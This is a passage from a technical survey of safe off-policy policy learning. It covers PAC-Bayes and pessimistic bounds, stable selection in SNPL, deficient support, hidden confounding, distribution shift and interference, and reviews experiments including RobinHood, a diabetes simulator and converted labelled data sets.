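1. Take one fixed rule d with importance weights wᵢ. For each record, calculate e^(λC(d)) · (1 − λwᵢcᵢ). The second factor averages 1 − λC(d), which is at most e^(−λC(d)), so the product averages at most 1.
2. Multiply these numbers over all n records. The records are independent, so the result, Z(d), also averages at most 1. By the definition of the smoothed estimate, Z(d) equals e^(λn(C(d) − Ĉ(d))).
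3. Average Z(d) over the rules, weighted by P. Because P does not depend on the log, this average also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. A standard inequality states that, for every Q, the Q-average of ln Z(d) is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of Z(d). Dividing by λn gives the bound.

Only step 3 can fail, and it does not involve Q. Step 4 holds with certainty for every Q, including one the analyst picked after examining the whole log. The proof also doesn't require support. An action missing from the log contributes 0, the worst possible cost on this scale, so the error is conservative.

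The added term penalizes policies far from the reference. With 1,000 records, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1/√n, it is 0.095 for the logging policy, 0.107 for the candidate, and 0.146 for the policy that always gives beginners B. With 10,000 records, the three values are 0.030, 0.034 and 0.046.

Sakhi and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest upper bound on cost. If that bound is below the current policy's cost, the service can switch to the new policy. Otherwise, it keeps collecting data. They treat the current policy's cost as known, apart from a small estimation error, so a strict guarantee of improvement would have to allow for that error. One of their bounds is a sum over records, so it suits the gradient methods that large models need.

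A service can also use these bounds to set a separate limit on dropout. It applies the bound to the dropout column and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound is at most 0.2. It doesn't need to run a safety test afterwards.

Earlier methods used similar formulas without the guarantee. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims started from a bound that holds for all policies, but one term in it cannot be calculated even for simple policies. They replaced that term with an adjustable weight on the estimated standard error. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a bound and can lead to a policy worse than the logging policy. Choosing the weight also requires held-out data and relies on the same noisy estimates that the method was meant to make safer.

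For a service that retrains its policy regularly, Haddouche and Sakhi extend the bound to a sequence of batches. After each batch, the algorithm learns from all records so far, including those that its earlier policies collected. A single δ limits the probability of error across all rounds, whereas with k separate safety tests the limit grows to kδ.

### Pessimism without a cost limit

Pessimism is choosing the policy with the best guaranteed result instead of the best estimate. For rewards, this means maximising a lower confidence bound. A policy that looks excellent on data from three students has a wide margin of error, so it ranks below one that looks good on data from three thousand.

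Pessimism also needs less from the log than one might expect. For the smoothed estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cost of the learned policy exceeds that of the best policy π* by at most

λ S(π*) + ( 2 KL(Q*‖P) + ln(2/δ) ) / (λn)

where Q* is the distribution that corresponds to π*, and S(π*) is the average of π*(a|x)c²/π₀(a|x)² over the logged records. Both terms depend only on the best policy. As *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) explains for a choice among finitely many policies, the log needs to cover only the actions that the best policy takes. The logging policy can ignore a hundred useless tutorials without making the guarantee worse.

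But pessimism about reward does not limit any other outcome. In the first tutoring example, the policy that matches the tutorial to the student has the highest expected reward, 0.68, but breaks the limit on the score gap between groups. A pessimistic learner becomes more likely to choose that policy as the log grows, because the uncertainty about the policy's reward shrinks.

### Learning and testing on the same records

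In *SNPL*, Cho and colleagues argue that splitting the log works badly when effects are small compared with the noise, because a policy that does well on one part often fails on the other. Union bounds over a long list of policies are also wasteful, since they protect against errors about policies the algorithm would never choose. SNPL uses the whole log both to choose a policy and to test it, but limits how much any single record can influence the choice.

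The condition comes from research on data privacy. A randomised algorithm is ε-stable if, for any two logs that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr(output from log 1 is in E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output from log 2 is in E)

If the choice of policies is ε-stable, ordinary confidence bounds calculated on the same log remain valid at a stricter failure probability:

δ′ = (δ − t) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/t)/2) )

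where t is any number between 0 and δ. Cho and colleagues set ε = γ/√n, so that n cancels out. For δ = 0.05 and the best choice of t, γ = 0.1 gives a δ′ of about 0.040. At γ = 0.5, the top of the range they recommend, δ′ is about 0.017.

The algorithm works through a fixed list of policies.

1. It draws a random threshold around zero.
2. For each policy it calculates a lower bound on how far each protected outcome clears its limit, takes the smallest of these, and adds random noise.
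3. It keeps the policy if the noisy number is above the threshold, and stops when it has kept a maximum number, such as ten.
4. It recalculates the bounds for the policies it kept, without noise and at the stricter level δ′. Among those with every bound above zero, it returns the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there are none, it returns the baseline policy.

Without the noise, changing one record could move a policy from certain rejection to certain acceptance, and no ε would satisfy the condition.

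The table compares the widths of the final bounds, computed with Hoeffding's formula for δ = 0.05 and one constraint. Widths are scaled so that the margin for a single fixed policy tested on the whole log is 1.

| Method | Records in the final bound | Policies covered | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate after a 40/60 split | 60% | 1 | 1.29 |
| Stable choice with γ = 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 1.36 |
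| Five candidates after a 40/60 split, union bound | 60% | 5 | 1.60 |
| Union bound over the whole list | 100% | 1,000 | 1.82 |

So SNPL's final margin is slightly wider than that of a single test after a split, but SNPL gives ten chances to pass instead of one.

The choice of those ten policies is questionable because the noise in step 2 is very large. With propensities of one half, 10,000 records, γ = 0.1 and at most ten policies kept, the paper's formulas give the noise a scale of about 32, while outcomes lie between 0 and 1. At that scale, the algorithm keeps policies almost at random, starting from the top of the list. The noise shrinks as the log grows, but reducing its scale to 0.1 would take about a billion records. The safety guarantee is unaffected, since step 4 uses no noise.

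SNPL also requires a finite list of policies that does not depend on the log. In their application, Cho and colleagues used most of the experiment's records to construct this list, so they could not reuse those records to choose or test a policy.

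## Theory: what a log cannot reveal

The failure probability δ covers only the error that arises when a log is unrepresentative by chance. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the log was collected and where the new policy will run. If one of these assumptions is false, the estimate can converge to the wrong value, and a longer log only narrows the confidence interval around that value.

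### Actions the log never contains

Suppose the tutoring service adds a tutorial C that no student has taken. A candidate policy gives half of the beginners A and half C. Among beginners, 25% drop out after A and 60% would drop out after C, while advanced students never drop out. Beginners make up 60% of students, so the candidate's true dropout rate is 25.5%, above the limit of 20%. The weighted estimate averages 7.5% because no record contains C, so it omits the 18 percentage points of dropout that C would cause.

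Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the general result. The estimate leaves out the expected outcome of the unlogged actions, weighted by how often the candidate would take them. As with clipping, this error is cautious for a reward that is never negative but hides harm when the outcome is a cost. Each estimator in effect makes its own assumption about C:

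| Method | Implied dropout rate after C | Average estimate for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting the dropouts | 0% | 7.5% |
| Self-normalised weighting | same as the average of the rest | 10.7% |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 30% for C | 30% | 16.5% |
| Weighting the students who stay | 100% | 37.5% |
| Truth | 60% | 25.5% |

The first three would let the candidate pass. Only the version that counts students who stay errs on the safe side.

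An average importance weight below 1 can indicate that the candidate takes unlogged actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected value of this average and the candidate's total probability of unlogged actions add up to 1. Here they are 0.7 and 0.3. The average is noisy, though. If the smallest propensity is 0.2, by their formula it takes about 18,400 records for the average to be within 0.05 of its expected value with 95% confidence. A service that still has its old decision rules would do better to list the actions they allowed.

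Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: ban the unlogged actions, fill in a value for them, or limit the total probability a policy may give them. In tests on image-classification and credit-card data, banning did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. Limiting the probability did well, and so did the doubly robust method until they gave its model fewer inputs. They measured reward, however. A service with a dropout limit should rank the remedies differently, because a policy that may take unlogged actions 10% of the time can cause up to 10 percentage points of dropout that the log cannot reveal.

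The service can still give C to a few beginners if it assumes that all of them will drop out. If it gives C to a share s of beginners and A to the rest, the overall dropout rate under that assumption is 0.15 + 0.45s, which stays within 20% if s is at most 1/9. So the service could give C to one beginner in nine without knowing anything about C, provided it knew the rate for A exactly.

### When a fixed rule made every decision

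Many public bodies use fixed rules for transparency, so everyone with the same context gets the same action. The log therefore has no outcomes for any other action in that context. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, work out the range of outcomes each alternative could have, and change the rule only where even the worst case is an improvement.

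Without further assumptions, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is 0 to 1, which rarely justifies any change. Assuming that similar people have similar outcomes can narrow it. Suppose the service gives B to everyone who scores 4 or more on an entry test and A to everyone else. At a score of 4, 10% drop out after B. If the rate after B changes by at most 3 percentage points per point of score, it is at most 13% at a score of 3 and 16% at a score of 2. If 15% drop out after A at both scores, the service can safely extend B to students who score 3, but not to those who score 2. In a similar example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the safe rule improved the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule.

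They applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whom to release before trial. It flags an arrestee as at risk of violent crime if he has at least 4 points on a scale that reached 6 in the data. In an experiment with 1,891 cases, the judge saw the assessment only in randomly chosen cases, but the flag always followed the fixed rule. To extrapolate, they assumed that the effect of showing a given flag changes gradually from one point total to the next. They set the maximum change at three times the largest jump in the data.

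The answer depended on how bad a violent crime is relative to a needless flag. If a crime was between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe rule was to flag only arrestees with 6 points, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, the method kept the existing rule, and many people would put the ratio far above 11. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the assessment's recommendation on cash bail.

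Three things weaken this guarantee. The limit on how fast effects change is a judgment that can't be checked from the log for people who never got the other action. The confidence level for the range of effects was only 80%. The theorem also allows a loss, up to an error term that shrinks as the log grows. With 1,891 records and δ = 0.05, one part of that term is already more than half of the largest utility at stake.

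### Collecting a better log

The alternative to extrapolating is to try the missing actions on some people, but those people bear the risk. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), for example, supplements a deficient log with online learning.

Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, look for the logging policy that yields the best data while earning at least a fraction α of the current policy's reward. If nothing is known about the rewards, the logging policy must give every action at least α times its current probability, because any action might be the only good one. Within this limit, they make the smallest action probability as large as possible, because it determines the largest importance weight.

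Suppose the current policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.8. A common approach is to mix the current policy with uniformly random choices, and the most random mixture that meets the limit is 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton instead multiply every probability by 0.8, which gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, then use the remaining 0.2 to raise the two lowest to 0.26 each. The largest possible weight falls from 4.9 to 3.8, so a Hoeffding bound of the same width needs 38% fewer records. If earlier data limit the possible rewards, a linear program can find a policy that explores more.

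But a floor on reward does not limit harm. If the rarest of the three actions caused every student who received it to drop out, and the other two caused no dropouts, Zhu and Kveton's policy would raise the dropout rate from 10% to 26%. A service with a dropout limit has to repeat the calculation with worst-case dropout rates.

Exploration can also happen in stages. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) update the policy a few times and let it explore more if earlier versions did better than required. They tested this on a document-labelling problem with 10,000 possible actions, 2,000 of which were missing from the first log. Methods that relied on a reward model broke the safety limit in all 30 runs with every logging policy. The staged method broke it only with five deployments and the best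 logging policy, in 2 of 30 runs. With a middling logging policy, going from one deployment to five raised the share of new actions from 3.2% to 6.7% and lowered the average reward from 110% to 101% of the logging policy's.

The safety limit in this method applies to the average over all deployments so far. With a dropout limit of 20%, if a first version has a dropout rate of 14%, a second version used with the same number of students could reach 26%. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but the students in the second group get no benefit from the first group's good results. The guarantee is also not exact, because Kiyohara and colleagues repeatedly use the held-out records during training to set how cautious the policy is. Even 0 failures in 30 runs is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

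### Facts the log omits

So far the service has chosen tutorials by a known rule or a random draw. Now suppose human tutors choose them instead. The tutors can tell which beginners are motivated and which are struggling, but the log records both groups only as "beginner".

| Type of beginner | Share | Chance that the tutor chose B | Dropout after A | Dropout after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 50% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
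| Struggling | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

B is worse than A for both motivated and struggling beginners. But 80% of the beginners who got B were motivated, so only 16% of the B group dropped out. Of those who got A, 80% were struggling, and 25% of the A group dropped out. If the limit on the dropout rate for beginners is 20%, giving everyone B looks safe in the log and giving everyone A looks unsafe. But 25% would actually drop out if everyone got B, which is over the limit, and 17.5% if everyone got A, which is under it.

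Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Every estimator in the earlier sections fails, including the doubly robust one, because its reward model and its propensities both omit the same fact. The bias can go either way. If the tutors had given B mostly to struggling beginners, B would have looked worse than it is.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a misleading observational study, which suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a parallel randomised trial, women who got the therapy had a dangerously higher rate of heart disease than those who did not, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions for the therapy later fell by 80%.

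When nobody can randomise, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou compare the nominal propensity, which is the probability of an action given only the recorded context, with the true propensity, which also depends on how the person would fare after the action, since the tutor may have had some idea of this. The analyst chooses a number Γ and assumes that the odds from these two probabilities differ by at most a factor of Γ.

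In the example, half of the beginners got B, so the nominal odds are 1 to 1. With Γ = 2, the true odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. The true propensity is then between 1/3 and 2/3, and the weight of a student who got B is between 1.5 and 3. In the worst case every recorded dropout has the largest weight, 1 + Γ. B's dropout rate could then be as high as

0.5 × 0.16 × (1 + Γ) = 0.08 × (1 + Γ)

With no hidden confounding, Γ is 1 and this gives the original 16%. The figure rises to the limit of 20% at Γ = 1.5 and to the true rate of 25% at about Γ = 2.1. A service that thinks its tutors' judgment could shift the odds by a factor of more than 1.5 should not accept B.

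An analyst can easily get too loose a bound by letting each weight vary separately and then dividing by the sum of the weights. At Γ = 2, this gives 27.6% instead of 24%, because it ignores the requirement that the true weights average 1. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies bounds without this slack. In its simulations, the advantage of Kallus and Zhou's method over a random policy shrank from 1.21 to 0.08 as confounding grew, and the paper's new estimator did best.

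For a "no loss" constraint, the analyst should find the worst-case difference between the new policy and the baseline. Kallus and Zhou do this, and keep the baseline policy where the data do not clearly support a change. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that this difference depends only on people whom the two policies would treat differently, so uncertainty about everyone else does not affect it.

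No amount of data from the same log can reveal Γ, but some logs contain other information that helps. If chance decided which tutor was on duty, and some tutors choose B more often than others, comparing tutors gives evidence about the effect of B. The tutor then serves as an instrumental variable, which affects the action and affects the outcome only through the action. Liao and colleagues combine instruments with other indirect evidence, such as recorded traces of the hidden fact, and then choose a policy pessimistically. Their guarantee limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, but not how much harm it does. It also replaces one assumption with others that are hard to check, for example that tutors who favour B do not also teach better.

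Random assignment avoids these problems. If a computer picks the tutorial at random with a stored probability, the choice cannot depend on anything outside the log.

### Propensities that nobody stored

Some logs contain every fact the decision-maker used, but not the probabilities with which it chose its actions. The analyst then has to estimate these propensities, and errors in them bias the weighted estimate just as wrongly stored propensities do. The analyst will underestimate harm if the propensities are too high and overestimate it if they are too low.

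A confidence bound that treats estimated weights as exact loses its coverage guarantee. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention that, without hidden confounding, a doubly robust method with estimated propensities can still learn policies at the best possible rate. That rate describes how quickly errors shrink in large logs, so it does not limit the error at 1,000 records.

With only a few contexts, the service doesn't need propensities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 beginners got B, and 30 of those 200 dropped out. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the 200 gives an upper bound of 23.7% on B's dropout rate at δ = 0.05, tighter than the 34.4% from weighting all 1,000 beginners with the correct propensity of 0.2. To bound the whole policy, the service does the same for each combination of context and action and splits δ among them. With thousands of combinations, most have almost no data, and the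 service has to rely on a model again.

### When the students change

The guarantee covers the population that produced the log, not next year's students.

Suppose a policy has a dropout rate of 28% among beginners and 5% among advanced students. With 60% beginners, the overall rate is 18.8%, which is within the limit of 20%. If an advertising campaign raises the share of beginners to 80%, the overall rate rises to 23.4%, even though the rate within each group has not changed. The estimate of 18.8%, which was right for the old mix, is then too low, and it would have been too high if the share of beginners had fallen.

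This kind of change is fairly easy to handle because the log contains both groups. If q is the share of beginners, the overall rate is 0.05 + 0.23q, so the policy stays within the limit if q is at most 65%. In practice the service would use an upper confidence bound on each group's rate. Giguere and colleagues (2022) built Seldonian algorithms for this situation in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. The user supplies the groups' new shares, or a range for them, and the safety test must hold for all the shares supplied.

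A change in how students respond is worse, because reweighting the old records cannot reveal it. For example, dropout may rise after every tutorial if a rival service starts offering free lessons. Data from elsewhere can help if some of it still applies. Liao and colleagues combine data from several sources, each of which shares some causal relationships with the place where the policy will run. The analyst has to specify which relationships carry over, and the result is invalid if they get this wrong. The simplest protection is to keep recording costs after the switch and go back to the old policy if they rise.

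### Records that affect one another

The bandit model assumes that one student's tutorial has no effect on another student, but limited supply breaks this assumption. Suppose B includes a call with a human tutor, and there are 100 calls a week for 400 new students. The old policy gave B to 80 students a week, so everyone who got B also got a call. A candidate that gives B to all 240 beginners leaves 140 of them without a call. The log contains no students who got B without a call, so if the call prevents dropouts, the estimated dropout rate is too low.

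*Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Narita and colleagues, 2026) adds two fields to each record, the remaining stock and whether the action used any of it. The independent unit is then a whole selling period rather than one customer. With week-long selling periods, a year of records would give only 52 units, and the importance weights would multiply within each week, so a safety bound would be practically useless.

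Tanaka and colleagues avoid the weights by predicting rewards with a model. In their example, a shop has one coupon each for 30%, 50% and 70% off, and every customer earns the shop the most with the 50% coupon. Giving each arriving customer the most profitable remaining coupon earns 420 on average. The best allocation earns 540 because it saves the 50% coupon for the customer with whom it earns the most. Their rule picks the coupon whose predicted reward for this customer is furthest above its average over all customers, and it finds the best allocation in this example. They study reward, however, and give no bound on harm.

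Students who take several lessons don't necessarily bias the estimate, but counting each lesson as a separate record makes the bound too narrow. The service can instead average each student's weighted costs and treat the result as one record. The limit then applies to the average student, and each student counts equally regardless of how many lessons they take.

Logging policies that learn while they collect data introduce another bias. Suppose half of all students drop out after a new tutorial. The service tries it on one student, and on a second only if the first one stays. Half of the time the observed dropout rate is 100%. Otherwise it is 0% or 50% with equal probability. The average across all cases is 62.5%, which exaggerates the harm because the trial ends when the first student drops out, and no later result can correct the estimate. In the same way, a policy that favours actions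 with high rewards can make other actions look worse than they are. Zhu and Kveton mention this bias as a reason for keeping the logging policy fixed during data collection.

Weighting removes the bias if the service records the propensity at the time of each decision and never lets it fall to zero. Hoeffding's inequality then still holds if the service fixed the number of records and the largest weight in advance. Student's t and the ordinary bootstrap lose their usual justification because both assume independent records. A policy that learns quickly also tends to make some actions very unlikely, which makes the largest weight very large.

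### Harm to individuals

Even a randomised log with accurate propensities can't show how many students a change makes worse off, because that depends on each student's outcomes under both actions. The log does limit the possible number. Let p_A and p_B be the dropout rates after actions A and B, and let h be the share of students who would stay after A but drop out after B.

1. Everyone in this group drops out after B, so h is at most p_B.
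2. Everyone in this group stays after A, so h is at most 1 − p_A.
3. The students who drop out after B are those in this group plus those who would drop out after either tutorial. The latter make up at most p_A, so h is at least p_B − p_A.

Together:

max(0, p_B − p_A) ≤ h ≤ min(p_B, 1 − p_A)

Kallus obtains the tightest range the data allow by applying such limits within each context. To see how using context helps, suppose the service in the first tutoring example moves everyone from the text tutorial to the video.

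| Students | Share | Dropout after text | Dropout after video | Share harmed by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 60% | 12% | 6% | 0% to 6% |
| Others | 40% | 2% | 7% | 5% to 7% |
| All, from the overall rates | 100% | 8% | 6.4% | 0% to 6.4% |
| All, from the two groups | 100% | 8% | 6.4% | 2% to 6.4% |

The switch lowers the overall dropout rate, so it passes a "no loss" test on dropout. But the overall rates alone don't show that at least 2% of all students drop out because of the switch and would have stayed if they had read the text.

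If the service's rule is that a change may drive out at most 5% of students, the service cannot tell from the log whether the switch complies. To be sure, it has to use the upper end of the range. For a rare harm, this is the dropout rate after the change, so an ordinary upper confidence bound of at most 5% on that rate is enough. The service will then reject some changes that harm hardly anyone, because that rate includes students who would have dropped out anyway.

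### Altered records

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that safety tests can be sensitive to tampered data. Large weights make such sensitivity likely. In the ten-record log, for example, deleting student 6 lowers the estimated dropout rate from 0.35 to 0.06. An ordinary confidence bound does not account for deleted or forged records, so the service has to protect the log, for instance by keeping a copy that the people who train the policy cannot edit.

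## Controlled experiments with tutoring, lending, recidivism and language models

To measure how often a safety test approves a harmful policy, researchers need to know which policies are harmful, and they cannot know this from a log alone. They therefore run the algorithms on labelled data sets and simulators, where they can calculate the true value of g, and count the mistakes.

### Turning labelled data into a log

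Suppose a data set lists the background of several thousand pupils and the final grade of each, in one of four bands. The usual conversion treats the four bands as actions and a correct guess as a reward of 1. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* uses these steps:

1. Take a pupil's background as the context.
2. Draw a band from a logging policy that the researcher has chosen.
3. Set the reward to 1 if the band matches the pupil's grade and to 0 otherwise.
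4. Store the context, action, reward and propensity, and hide the grade from the learner.

If a pupil's grade is in band C and a uniformly random logging policy draws B, the record has a reward of 0 and a propensity of 0.25. This record rules out B but doesn't identify which of the other three bands is right.

The researcher still has the grades, so if a candidate policy guesses C for this pupil with probability 0.7, its expected reward for him is exactly 0.7. Averaging these expected rewards over pupils whose records were withheld from the learner gives the policy's true reward without importance weights, with a small error because the number of pupils is finite. The same method gives the true reward gap between two groups. In the log, the pupil contributes 0 to the weighted estimate in three conversions out of four, and 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 in the fourth. These contributions average 0.7, but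 the estimate from any single log can be far off. The researcher can repeat the conversion hundreds of times and count how often the algorithm returns a policy with g above zero.

The conversion also removes most of the problems in the previous section. The propensities are exact because the researcher's program drew the actions. The program used only the recorded context, so there is no hidden confounding, and the held-out cases come from the same population as the log. A low failure count on converted data is evidence that the bound and the search work when the assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold in a hospital or a bank. The actions also have no effect on anyone. Guessing that a pupil will get a C does not change his grade, so the "reward" measures the accuracy of the prediction, not any benefit to the pupil.

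### How many trials a failure count needs

If an algorithm's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

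An experiment meant to confirm δ = 0.05 therefore needs at least 59 trials if none fails, or 93 if one does. Thirty trials are too few, because an algorithm that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 21% chance of getting through them without a failure.

These rates count every trial, including those that ended in No Solution Found. If only 40 of 200 trials return a policy and all 40 policies are safe, the failure rate among returned policies could still be 7.2%. The formula also assumes independent trials, but most experimenters repeatedly split or resample one data set. If each trial draws 400 of the same 1,000 records, any two trials share 160 records on average. More trials then give a more precise failure rate for that data set, but they don't show how often the method would fail on other data.

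### RobinHood on tutorials, loans and recidivism

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on three applications: a tutoring system, loan approval and criminal recidivism. They set δ to 5% and ran 30 or 50 trials in each. They measured the average reward, the solution rate (how often the algorithm returned a policy) and the failure rate (how often it returned a policy that broke the constraint). The table above shows that even 50 trials without a failure could not confirm that the failure rate is at most 5%.

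They compared RobinHood with three other offline algorithms. POEM comes from Swaminathan and Joachims' work on counterfactual risk minimization, and Offset Tree reduces the choice among many actions to a series of two-way choices. Neither receives the constraint, so their failures show only that an algorithm that ignores a constraint can violate it. The third, NaïveFairBandit, is a more useful comparison because it receives the constraint and searches much as RobinHood does. Unlike RobinHood, it does not widen its confidence intervals, has no safety test and always returns a policy.

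For the tutoring study, Metevier and colleagues invented a mathematical operation that no participant could already know:

A $ B = B × (A/10, rounded up)

People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, took one of three tutorials on an operation written $, for which 16 $ 4 is 4 × 2 = 8. They then answered ten questions. The first tutorial explained the operation with computer code and worked examples. The second was deliberately convoluted and had fewer examples. The third gave men a straightforward definition and women a false one. The full log has 2,581 records, 1,403 from women and 1,178 from men. A separate experiment with two tutorials used 1,988 records.

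In the experiment with the biased tutorial, Metevier and colleagues reweighted the records to imitate a population that was 80% male, which can give a discriminatory tutorial the higher average score. Suppose an unbiased tutorial gives everyone an average score of 0.6, while the biased one gives men 0.8 and women 0.1. With equal numbers of men and women, the biased tutorial averages 0.45, below the unbiased one. With 80% men it averages 0.66, so a learner that maximises the average and has no access to gender will choose it. The reweighting also makes estimates less precise, so the 2,581 reweighted records estimate an overall average only about as precisely as 1,750 ordinary ones.

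The constraints concerned the expected scores of men and women separately. A NeurIPS reviewer read them as requiring each group's expected score to stay in line with its average in the data. If this reading is right, they are "no loss" constraints applied to each group.

This experiment has real outcomes, but it lacks the main advantage of labelled data, because each participant took only one tutorial and nobody knows how they would have scored after another. The researchers trained on 80% of the records, which left about 516 for evaluation. The "true" value of g is itself a weighted estimate from those records, so a policy close to the limit can easily be counted as safe when it is unsafe, or the reverse.

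The loan experiments used a German credit data set, with up to 400 records for training. Every applicant in it has a repayment label, so each must have received a loan, and the results apply only to people like them. One experiment limited the difference between the approval rates of men and women to 23 percentage points. Over 50 trials, RobinHood's reward came closer to those of Offset Tree and NaïveFairBandit as the log grew. But the policies with the highest reward happened to meet the limit, so the other algorithms also soon returned policies that met it. This makes the experiment a weak test, because an algorithm could satisfy the constraint while ignoring it.

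One of the NeurIPS reviewers noticed a similar pattern in the paper's plots and asked why the other algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the training data grew. A likely reason is that accurate estimates are enough to find the best policy when that policy is safe. The safety test matters most when the log is small or when reward and safety conflict, as with the biased tutorial.

The policies that RobinHood returned in the loan experiment probably passed the safety test with Student's t, which Metevier and colleagues also used, because the log was too small for Hoeffding's inequality. Of 400 training records, 240 went to the safety test. Even if these were 120 men and 120 women, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 split between the groups gives a margin of 0.124 for each. RobinHood's pseudocode adds the two margins without cutting the intervals off at 0 and 1, so the upper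 bound on the gap is at least 0.248, and even a policy that approved everybody would have failed a limit of 0.23. In the tutoring experiment, Metevier and colleagues used the bootstrap. Their results are thus mostly evidence about RobinHood with approximate bounds, and the exact version would have returned No Solution Found far more often.

In another experiment on loans, Metevier and colleagues compared RobinHood with online algorithms. They fitted a model to the credit data, used it to simulate the reward of any decision, and let the online algorithms learn from one applicant at a time. RobinHood's failure rate stayed within the accepted 5%. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since RobinHood was designed to learn from a fixed log.

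The constraint in that experiment limited disparate impact, so that one group's approval rate would not be too small a fraction of the other's. The reported tolerance is ε = −0.8, and the printed constraint subtracts ε from a ratio of approval rates. That ratio is never negative, so g would be at least 0.8 for every policy and RobinHood would always have returned No Solution Found. It did return policies, so the run must have used another form, most likely 0.8 minus the smaller of the two ratios. That form requires each group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other's.

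Another of their printed formulas could do more damage, because it would not cause an obvious breakdown. Equalized odds requires men and women to have the same false-positive rate and the same true-positive rate. The formula instead compares the false-positive rate of each gender with the true-positive rate of the other:

g = |FPR(women) − TPR(men)| + |FPR(men) − TPR(women)| − ε

A perfect lender, who approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, has false-positive rates of 0 and true-positive rates of 1, so g is 2 − ε and the lender fails the test. For a lender who flips a coin, all four rates are 0.5, so g is −ε and the lender passes. RobinHood's guarantee would still hold for this formula. The formula appears as an example of how to write a constraint, and nothing suggests that the experiments used it, but it shows how important it is to check g before running the algorithm.

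The recidivism experiment used data released by ProPublica, a news organisation, and again used 40% of it for training. Such data can include only the offences that the authorities know about. If the police watch one group more closely, a policy's error rates may differ between groups even when they appear equal on the labels, and more trials on the same labels would not reveal this. According to the abstract, RobinHood produced fair policies in all three applications, with performance competitive with the other algorithms.

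### A simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a detailed simulation of the metabolism of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each record covers one day. The safety constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the initial policy. The researchers can run any policy in the simulator for as long as they like, so they can measure g without labels or importance weights.

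For comparison, they ran an algorithm that estimated the reward of every policy by importance weighting and returned the one with the highest estimate. The reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. Some of these policies also earned less reward than the initial one. The penalty helped little because the algorithm calculated it from the same noisy estimates, so a policy whose harm was underestimated by chance got too small a penalty.

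The Seldonian algorithm did not return a harmful policy in any of its 200 trials, which puts its failure rate in this simulation at no more than 1.5%. It improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data, or roughly 30 to 150 records, whereas exact bounds usually need thousands. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm quasi-Seldonian because it relies on approximate assumptions, such as normally distributed averages. The absence of harmful policies suggests that these assumptions did no harm for this patient and this type of policy. Thomas and colleagues do not recommend either algorithm for direct clinical use, and they expect any real application to need a more complicated policy.

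### Guaranteed improvement over the logging policy

PAC-Bayes bounds remove the need for a separate safety test only if they are tight enough to be useful. Sakhi and colleagues tested whether they are on four converted data sets. Each item in FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b has one correct label, while items in NUS-WIDE-128 and Mediamill can have several.

They learned a logging policy from 5% of the training data and used it to generate a log from the other 95%, which kept the reference distribution independent of the log. They could vary the logging policy from nearly random to nearly deterministic by changing one parameter. The cost was −1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and δ was 0.05. They counted an improvement as guaranteed if the upper bound on the new policy's cost was below the logging policy's cost.

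An older PAC-Bayes bound, which had inspired an earlier learning method, did not guarantee an improvement in any of their settings. On some data sets it was above 0, the worst possible cost, and so gave no information. Their first bound guaranteed an improvement in most settings but sometimes failed to on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was close to deterministic. Their second bound guaranteed an improvement in every setting, provided they first subtracted −0.5 from every cost.

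This works for much the same reason as the additive correction to the weighted estimate. If ξ is the number subtracted, the variance term in the bound is multiplied by the larger of ξ² and (1 + ξ)². That factor is 1 when ξ is 0 and 0.25 when ξ is −0.5, the middle of the cost range. However, the bound must then include half of a term for the bias that clipping causes. This term disappears when ξ is 0, because clipping can then bias the estimate only towards caution.

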